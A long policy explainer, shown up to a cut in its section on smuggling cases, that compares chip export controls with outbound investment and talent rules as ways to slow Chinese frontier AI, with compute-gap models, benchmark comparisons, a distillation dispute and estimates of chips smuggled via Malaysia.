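# Investment and Talent Controls Compared with Chip Controls as Ways to Shape Who Reaches Frontier AI

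## Money, people and chips as points of control

Governments use several kinds of law to influence which countries and companies can build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Export controls on chips get most of the attention, but states also limit what their own investors may fund abroad, review foreign buyers of domestic companies, and regulate where researchers may study, work and travel. Each of these rules is a lever, a way for a government to change an actor's access to something needed for frontier AI. Governments hope to steer diffusion, the spread of the ability to build or use frontier AI to more countries, companies or groups. Most of the law concerns the United States and China, which are far ahead of all other countries in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data from the research organisation Epoch AI.

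### What goes into a frontier model

A developer begins by designing a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Specialised chips then run enormous quantities of text and other data through the network, adjusting the weights as they go. Further rounds of training make the result usable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems) as the three technical inputs to this process. Skilled people have to produce and combine all three, and money pays for both the people and the inputs.

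Training compute is measured in operations, or single arithmetic steps, and can reach figures such as 10^25, or ten trillion trillion. Because chips differ in speed, stocks of them are usually counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their maximum speed in one low-precision number format, and warns that the result is approximate because memory and software also affect what a chip can do. The industry had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably account for under 4 million. Large cloud companies hold much of the rest. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

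Money affects a model only through what it buys, mostly chips, electricity and salaries. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026). Some investors also find customers, help with hiring and advise on management, and a young company may value that help as much as the funds.

Skilled people contribute to AI progress in ways that spending figures don't show. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the network design underlying today's language models, whose inventors used about as much data and compute as others already had. Researchers also have tacit knowledge, which they pass on by working together and which papers and code don't fully contain. For example, an engineer who has kept a training run going through weeks of hardware failures knows things that nobody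 has written down.

Better algorithms and other methods let a developer get more capability from the same budget. They spread through published papers, code and people who change jobs. A developer can also learn from a finished product through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Four properties that decide how well a lever grips

A government's ability to control an input depends on whether officials can count it, whether it can be in two places at once, how many suppliers it has, and whether the government can take it back afterwards.

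| | Chips | Money | People | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials count it? | Yes, approximately | Deal by deal, if investors report | Heads yes, skill hardly | No |
| Can it be in two places at once? | No, but distant users can rent it | No, but any dollar replaces any other | No, but colleagues learn what a person knows | Yes, in unlimited copies |
| How many suppliers? | A handful at key steps | Thousands | Many universities and employers, and each person decides | Anyone who holds a copy |
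| Can a government take it back? | Rarely after delivery; at once if rented | It can force a sale of shares, but the company keeps the cash | It can end a visa, but the knowledge leaves with the person | No |

Chips are the easiest of the three inputs to regulate. Sastry and colleagues argue that large clusters are detectable because they hold thousands of specialised chips and draw a great deal of power, that a seller can exclude a buyer from a physical object, and that a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can regulate those companies can control the supply of nearly all advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that studying deep learning, a compute-intensive branch of AI, biases their analysis towards finding compute important. This bias matters less now that every leading general-purpose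 model comes from that branch. Still, an input can be easy to control without being the one the target lacks.

Even chip controls have leakage, meaning that some of the restricted input still reaches the target, legally or illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Malaysia is a third country here, one that neither imposes the restrictions nor is their target, but through which goods, money or companies can pass. The target can also switch to another source, which is called substitution. When Washington tightened controls on the H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, official Nvidia exports to China paused, and within a year Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, according to Epoch AI. That ranking uses rated speed, and Huawei's chips may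 do worse in practice.

Money is interchangeable, so a Chinese company that loses an American investor can replace the funds with an equal sum from anyone else, including its own parent company. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model shook US technology stocks in early 2025, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Officials can inspect a single transaction closely, but capital also moves through pooled funds, whose investors may not know where their money will end up. American regulators therefore ask what an investor knew at the time of the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that the US Treasury can void a prohibited transaction or order the investor to sell. If the investor sells, the shares change hands but the company keeps the money it raised. An investor's advice and contacts are harder to replace, and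 Treasury aims its programme at deals likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits".

People differ from chips and money because they decide for themselves where to work. A researcher weighs salary, colleagues, family, politics and the chance to work on something interesting. A state can count visas and residents, but a headcount doesn't show that a few hundred individuals may matter more than the next ten thousand. Cancelling a researcher's visa can also backfire, because the researcher may take tacit knowledge to the country the host government wanted to keep it from.

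Methods are the hardest to control. Once a paper or a model's weights have been published, no rule can recall them. Governments mostly try to control methods indirectly, by regulating the people who know them or the companies that own them.

### Denying, keeping and attracting

Debates about these levers often run together three aims that call for different rules and different evidence.

*Denying a rival* means slowing a competitor's access to an input. Chip export controls serve this aim, and so do outbound investment rules, which limit what a country's own investors may fund abroad. Controls can also deny access to people inside the country. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Judging whether denial has worked requires comparing the rival's progress with the progress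 it would have made without the rule, which nobody can observe directly.

Some controls aim to keep the technology and people a country already has. Inbound investment screening, in which a government reviews foreign investors who buy into domestic companies, protects technology that a new owner could take abroad. Exit controls, by which a state blocks or vets its own residents' travel or emigration, keep skilled people in the country, and China applies them to some of its AI researchers. A country that hosts many foreign scientists can measure how well it retains them by the stay rate, the share of foreign-born researchers still working there after a set number of years.

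*Attracting more* covers subsidies for chip factories, easier visas, research funding and openness to foreign capital. Its success is measured by arrivals and by new plants and laboratories, regardless of what the rival does.

A country wants its rival short of chips, its own chip companies prosperous and foreign manufacturers building on its soil. It has similar aims for capital, which it wants to keep at home and attract from abroad. These aims conflict most over people, because a rule that keeps a Chinese student out of an American laboratory denies China some training but also deprives the laboratory of a researcher. The conflict over money is milder. The 2023 American order on outbound investment reaffirmed a policy of open investment while making exceptions to it, and the Congressional Research Service asks whether the newer rules could make the United States less competitive as a destination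 for investment than economies without them. American business groups also worry that foreign firms will take whatever market share in China their members give up.

One event can also count differently under each aim. Manus, a Chinese AI start-up with funding from the American firm Benchmark Capital, moved its legal home to Singapore. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, an October 2026 note from a research firm that follows China's economy, Treasury struggled to justify its review of the investment after the move. The move hindered officials in Washington, whose aim was denial, while for officials in Beijing it was a failure to keep a promising company.

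### How the rules accumulated

The American rules first covered foreign investment in the United States, and covered American investment abroad only five years later. In 2018 some members of Congress wanted to cover both, but lawmakers and officials weakened or removed the outbound provisions, partly under business pressure, and tightened export controls instead.

- **2018:** Congress strengthens the review of foreign investors through the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) and reforms export controls on emerging technologies.
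- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
- **August 9, 2023:** President Biden orders the Treasury to set up an outbound investment programme covering semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.
- **January 2, 2025:** The outbound rule takes effect, with China (including Hong Kong and Macau) as its only target.
- **December 2025:** Congress writes the programme into law for seven years in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act and adds five countries, among them Russia and Iran.
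- **October 2026:** China's government, which Rhodium Group describe as building up outbound restrictions in parallel, proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

On October 22, 2026, the US Treasury proposed replacement rules that would ban investment in any Chinese AI system, whatever its training compute. The statute requires final rules by March 13, 2027.

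### Where the leading developers stand in late 2026

American companies lead, but the size of their lead depends a good deal on how it is measured. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, runs a benchmark of 206 difficult professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first as of late November, with 19.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second, with 16.4%. The best model from any other company, one of Google's Gemini 4 series, scored 10.9%, so every Chinese model scored lower than that. Safety filters that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks lowered the two leaders' scores, so their true advantage is somewhat larger.

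In late October, a broader composite index from Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese entry, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, at 46. Under the previous version of the index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, was 3 points instead of 12. Artificial Analysis has since added harder tests and moved most of the index to questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance, so some of the earlier closeness came from the choice of tests. Kimi did lead every American model on one component, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, though Kan and colleagues regard that test as nearly exhausted.

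Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, according to an Epoch AI comparison whose newest model dates from December 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), suggests a shorter gap in cyberattack skills. Two Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

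In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one measure of model intelligence. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). But in joint government tests that month, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 on average reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5 with their safeguards switched off to show their full ability. These results suggest that the American lead is larger than the summer headlines implied, but still short enough for a control that added six months to matter.

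The American and Chinese AI industries also differ in how many companies compete. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. The Chinese companies include Alibaba, the phone maker Xiaomi, the Tsinghua University spin-off Z.ai, and the food delivery company Meituan, which released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. If a US regulator cut off any one of these Chinese companies from foreign money or hardware, the others would still be operating.

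## Finding which input holds a developer back

Cutting a developer off from foreign money or hardware slows it down only if it was short of that input. A company with plenty of cash but too few chips loses little when an American investor leaves, and a ban on chip sales does little to a company that can't afford chips anyway. Anyone designing a control therefore first has to find out which input the target is short of, and a simple model helps with that.

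### Two limits on compute

Let B be the money a developer can spend on chips after paying its staff, p the price of a chip, and N the number of chips that anyone will sell or rent to it. Usable compute, C, is the number of chips it can afford or the number it can get, whichever is smaller:

C = min(B / p, N)

The developer's methods decide how much it gets out of those chips. If A stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning the useful training that each operation delivers, then effective compute, E, is

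E = A × C

Chip controls lower N, and outbound investment rules lower B. Rules about where researchers may work affect A, which depends on people and ideas.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) uses the H100's original retail price of $44,000 in its comparison of Chinese and Western chips. At that price, a developer with $4.4 billion could buy 100,000 H100s. If export controls left only 50,000 within its reach, an investment rule that cut its budget by 20% would not change how many it got, because the remaining $3.52 billion would still pay for 80,000. The rule would reduce the number of chips only if it cut the budget by more than 50%.

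A poorer developer with $1.1 billion faces the same market and can afford 25,000 chips. A 20% cut in its funding reduces that to 20,000 and lowers its effective compute by 20%. Tightening export controls until only 40,000 chips were available would make no difference to this company. Both developers are small by American standards. OpenAI's data centres have the power capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

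In practice the two limits affect each other. Scarcity raises p because a company that buys through intermediaries pays more than the list price, so a strict enough chip control can leave even a rich developer short of money. A chip-limited developer can also spend spare cash on salaries, which raises A, so the 20% cut may still hurt it a little.

Officials seldom know B or N, but they can watch what a developer does. A developer short of chips pays premiums, rents servers abroad and accepts weaker hardware. One short of money passes up chips it could legally buy and looks for investors.

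### Turning lost compute into months

A developer that loses compute can regain its former capability by waiting for its methods to improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. The paper places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It measures how much capability rises with training compute alone within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. It then uses that relationship to estimate how much of the improvement among leading models came from extra compute, and attributes the rest to better algorithms.

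If a control divides a developer's compute by k, and efficiency multiplies by g every year, the delay is

months lost = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

With g at 6, halving a developer's compute delays it by about 4.6 months, and a 20% loss delays it by 1.5 months. The investment rule in the example would therefore delay the poorer developer by about 1.5 months.

This conversion is rough. Across the three Llama families, the yearly gain ranged from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold. At the low end, a developer that loses half its compute never recovers, and at the high end it recovers in two months. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they found a yearly gain of about ninefold. A forum post, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), suggests 4.5-fold. Progress used to be slower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural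 Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months.

The formula also assumes that the developer's chip stock stays fixed after the loss, although most stocks are growing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A developer whose stock grows that fast and whose methods improve sixfold a year raises its effective compute about 20-fold a year and makes up for a halving in 2.8 months. The 4.6-month figure applies when a control freezes the developer's stock.

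| Yearly gain | Basis | Months lost: 20% less compute | Months lost: half the compute | Months lost: one-seventh of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 5.2 | 16 | 45 |
| 4.5× | *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | 1.8 | 5.5 | 16 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 1.5 | 4.6 | 13 |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 1.2 | 3.8 | 11 |
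| 20× | 6× efficiency and a chip stock growing 3.3× | 0.9 | 2.8 | 8 |

### Where better methods come from

The formula treats efficiency as something that improves by itself, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, times research compute to the power 0.45. If a developer halves its research compute and keeps its staff, progress slows to 73% of its earlier pace, and a sixfold yearly gain becomes 3.7-fold. After a year, the developer's effective compute is 3.2 times lower than it would have been, instead of 2 times lower. 4.6 months is therefore too low for a company that has to discover everything itself.

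By the same equation, a developer that loses a fifth of its research labour progresses about 12% more slowly, and one that loses a fifth of its research compute progresses about 10% more slowly. These figures depend on the equation's exponents, which are one modelling choice among several, and "labour" here includes work done by AI systems. The equation can't show what happens if the fifth that leaves includes the two or three people whose ideas mattered most.

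Followers can also learn from others which ideas worked and skip most of the failed experiments, so their delay is shorter than the formula gives. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the cost of matching an existing capability falls far faster than sixfold a year. A commenter calculated a 16- to 26-fold yearly drop for some levels of capability, but thought the method overstated the true rate. Even a 16-fold drop would cut the delay from a halving to three months.

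Some methods, though, bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. It might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations and make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A developer with few chips may therefore gain less from the same paper than a rival with more chips. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of progress at every scale, because they lacked the data to test for a difference.

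### Algorithms against compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

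About 33,000 H100s can complete 10^26 operations in three months if each sustains 40% of its rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If Epoch AI is right that some 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up a third of China's total at the end of 2025, the country had roughly 2 million. One such training run would occupy less than 2% of them, so chip controls at their present strength can't stop a large Chinese company from training a model with that much computation.

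Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all use it. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers use most of their chips for the work around the final training run and for serving customers, and a chip shortage hurts both.

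Outside estimates partly agree with Kaplan. In the data of Ho and colleagues, leading models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year, and better algorithms alone would have delivered about 0.3 points, a little over half, which is weaker than "dominated". Kaplan has inside figures and covers a later period, but was writing about how to limit frontier development, and Anthropic has wanted a lower compute threshold in AI laws since June. Vladimir Nesov, replying on LessWrong to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that "most" models leaves room for the largest ones, such as Fable, to have used more than 10^26.

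Kaplan's figures make talent controls look stronger than they would from compute counts alone, since people produce the algorithms. Chips still matter because researchers need them to find out which of their ideas work.

### The chip gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its strongest chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate, and still estimated its compute at 5% of Nvidia's that year, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei's production in 2026 will be 1% to 2% of American production.

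The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's share could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Manufacturing at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is another difficulty. Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with about 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. They also described Huawei's programming tools as unstable and poorly documented.

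Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", though he had a commercial interest because Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips there. Blablová and Rahman found some support for his claim, as the speed gap between the best Western and Chinese chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. But they expected China to stay at least one generation behind, and Epoch AI now expects the gap to widen to about 17.5-fold in 2027.

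China's chip production understates the compute its developers have, because they also use imported chips. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China holds 18% of the chips by number, but many are less powerful.

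Feith (2026) reports in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the US Senate, that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint. David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, was arguing for stricter controls and had reason to pick statements that supported his case. But the companies' purchases also suggest that chips are the constraint. Blablová and Rahman found that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training, as companies do when good chips are scarce.

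The Chinese government's behaviour fits less well. Washington allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, yet China had received none by April 2026. Feith suggests that officials in Beijing may want to push developers towards Huawei, or that buyers were waiting for something better. In the model, Beijing can also lower N.

Money may limit Chinese AI developers almost as much as chips do. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the US lifted all its chip controls, large groups such as Alibaba could buy many more chips, but a start-up might soon run out of money.

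Converting the compute gap into months gives a rough check on this analysis. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If both countries' compute grows 3.3-fold a year and their methods improve sixfold a year, China should be about eight months behind. That is close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured on average and the eight that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4. The match is partly luck, because neither country's compute is held by a single developer, and China's is spread over dozens of companies, which should make its lag longer than this estimate.

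### Papers, open weights and distillation

Chip, investment and talent rules all leave open three routes by which methods reach a follower.

American export rules exempt published information, so a technique in a public paper is available to any competent team. Developers decide for themselves whether to publish less. Publication is riskier when frontier training needs few chips. As backslashN points out, Plan A, a proposed framework for slowing AI development, would make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that officials could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. That theory is harder to defend if 33,000 chips are enough for frontier training.

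Open-weight models give other developers even more than papers do. Anyone who downloads the weights benefits from the original training compute without owning the chips that supplied it, and can adapt the model with a small fraction of those chips. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so an American ban on publishing weights would leave the best ones available.

Distillation works even on models whose weights are secret, because a developer needs only the stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. Training on those answers reduces the number of experiments the developer has to run and lets it benefit from compute already used to build the stronger model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute in the final training run can understate what it took to produce the model's abilities. Distillation requires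 a stronger model to copy, so it helps a follower keep up more than it helps it overtake.

American officials made distillation a public dispute in 2026. The White House released a memo on it in April, and Feith told the Senate in June that Chinese laboratories were using distillation at scale, calling it "the mass IP theft of the AI age". On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*.

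According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), Chinese officials had already responded to the charge in talks in July, where they defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is indeed common in the industry and not in itself illegal. The American complaint is about how it was done, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using a model's answers to build a competitor.

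The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The compute figures are not enough to settle this. If chip stocks stayed flat, a sevenfold compute gap would mean a lag of 13 months, and copying of all kinds could explain why Chinese models are only seven or eight months behind. If stocks are growing, the expected lag is eight months, which is about the actual lag even without copying. But that calculation assumes Chinese developers are as efficient as American ones, and copying may be part of the reason they are.

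Feith's proposed remedy is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill under which the government would identify foreign actors who extract capabilities from American models and warn the models' owners. The owners would still have to block these actors themselves. They can close suspicious accounts, but because they sell access to the public, a distiller can open new ones under other names.

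## Measuring what chip controls stop and what gets through

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chip sales generate invoices and customs records, so the effects of chip controls are easier to trace than those of investment and talent controls, which makes chip controls a good basis for comparison. Researchers can estimate how much compute China has now by adding up its legal imports, domestic production, smuggled chips and the chips its companies rent abroad, but they can only guess how much it would have had without the controls.

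### The rules since November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, tightened the rules on November 19, 2026, with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027. It usually writes its own rules, but according to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this one.

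Shipping advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now requires a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the rule's stated reason as "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company building in Malaysia can therefore keep importing chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence.

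The rule also covers rented compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, explains that a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

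"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, that many would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

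The limit applies to a single site or to several sites networked to work as one. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites, which would be useless for a large training run but adequate for experiments and serving customers. The supplier's knowledge also matters, and Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysian regulations don't require data centres to reveal their users. BIS tried to reduce this problem by also requiring a licence when a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived.

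Chinese companies can still legally buy Chinese chips, rent computing power below the limit, and rent above it for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which the rule exempts. They can also apply to buy Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved such sales to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen its users to keep barred parties from logging in remotely.

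A cap of one half is generous given China's small share of the world's AI compute, but no H200s had been delivered by April 2026, so the channel has had little practical effect.

### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It counts smuggled chips both as they leave legitimate supply chains outside China and as they reach buyers inside it. The two totals should be roughly equal, because every smuggled chip has to pass through both points.

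Epoch AI counted diverted chips by listing the cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had described, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up about nine-tenths of that.

Epoch AI then discounts the allegations by assuming that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the chips that Megaspeed can't account for. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to about 153,000.

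Most smuggling probably goes unnoticed, so the figure has to go up. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and reporters have detected 25% of diverted chips, and dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives about 610,000. It based this rate partly on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect 33%. It chose a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

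Nobody knows the true detection rate, so Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80%, though one of its footnotes gives the upper limit as 60%. It accounts for this and the other uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the total many times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain input. The simulation gives a median of 530,000 diverted H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate accounts for most of that range, since dividing 153,000 by 0.8 gives 190,000 and dividing it by 0.1 gives 1.5 million.

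The resale count starts from the dealers who sell restricted chips inside China, where such sales are legal. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. In a middle case, 75 dealers sell 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 in total. Because some buyers arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the year's total to about 146,000 chips. For 2025, it widens the range of dealers and allows for some very large ones during the months when the US government blocked the H20. The resale simulation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

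Epoch AI then averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion simulation because indictments contain specific quantities. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Calculating this as a share of China's compute also requires the amount China obtained by other means. Epoch AI rounds the known allegations to 300,000 and estimates that this equals a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself.

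300,000 / 0.25 = 1.2 million

660,000 / (1.2 million + 660,000) = 35%

If the United States had stopped all smuggling, China would have lost about a third of the compute on its soil, with an interval of 19% to 57%. If methods improve sixfold a year, that loss amounts to a delay of about three months, with an interval of about one and a half to six months.

Smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Smugglers had switched to Nvidia's newer B200, about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and the H20 ban had given Chinese companies another reason to buy from them.

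### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade gap

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate for 2024 alone in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median is 140,000 smuggled chips, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate is based on a model of both small shell companies that buy from resellers and larger front companies that pose as cloud providers. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers the sellers' figures unreliable.

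*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, covers every source of compute. It estimates legal imports at 460,000 H100-equivalents, Chinese production at 904,000 and smuggled chips at 452,000.

| H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 million | 1.36 million |
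| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total inside China | 1.86 million | 1.82 million |
| Smuggled share of that total | 35% | 25% |
| Rented abroad | not counted | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) |

The three smuggling estimates are less reliable than their agreement suggests. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI modelled its resale count on CNAS's method, so an error in CNAS's work would affect all three. The estimates also depend heavily on a few big cases. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro allegations became public.

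Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on informants or dealers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records of their trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's total.

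Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons. Importers often record where goods were made, while exporters record where they are going next, so a Malaysian-built server that travels through Hong Kong can appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. The data don't show which chips the servers contained. Still, the gap is consistent with what investigators have alleged about Malaysia, and importers in China, where reselling restricted chips is legal, have less reason to hide a purchase than exporters in Malaysia.

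### From Singapore to Malaysia, and perhaps to China

Most of the cases behind these estimates are still allegations. In the largest, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, on charges of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China. A plea deal supports the much smaller Hao Global case, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

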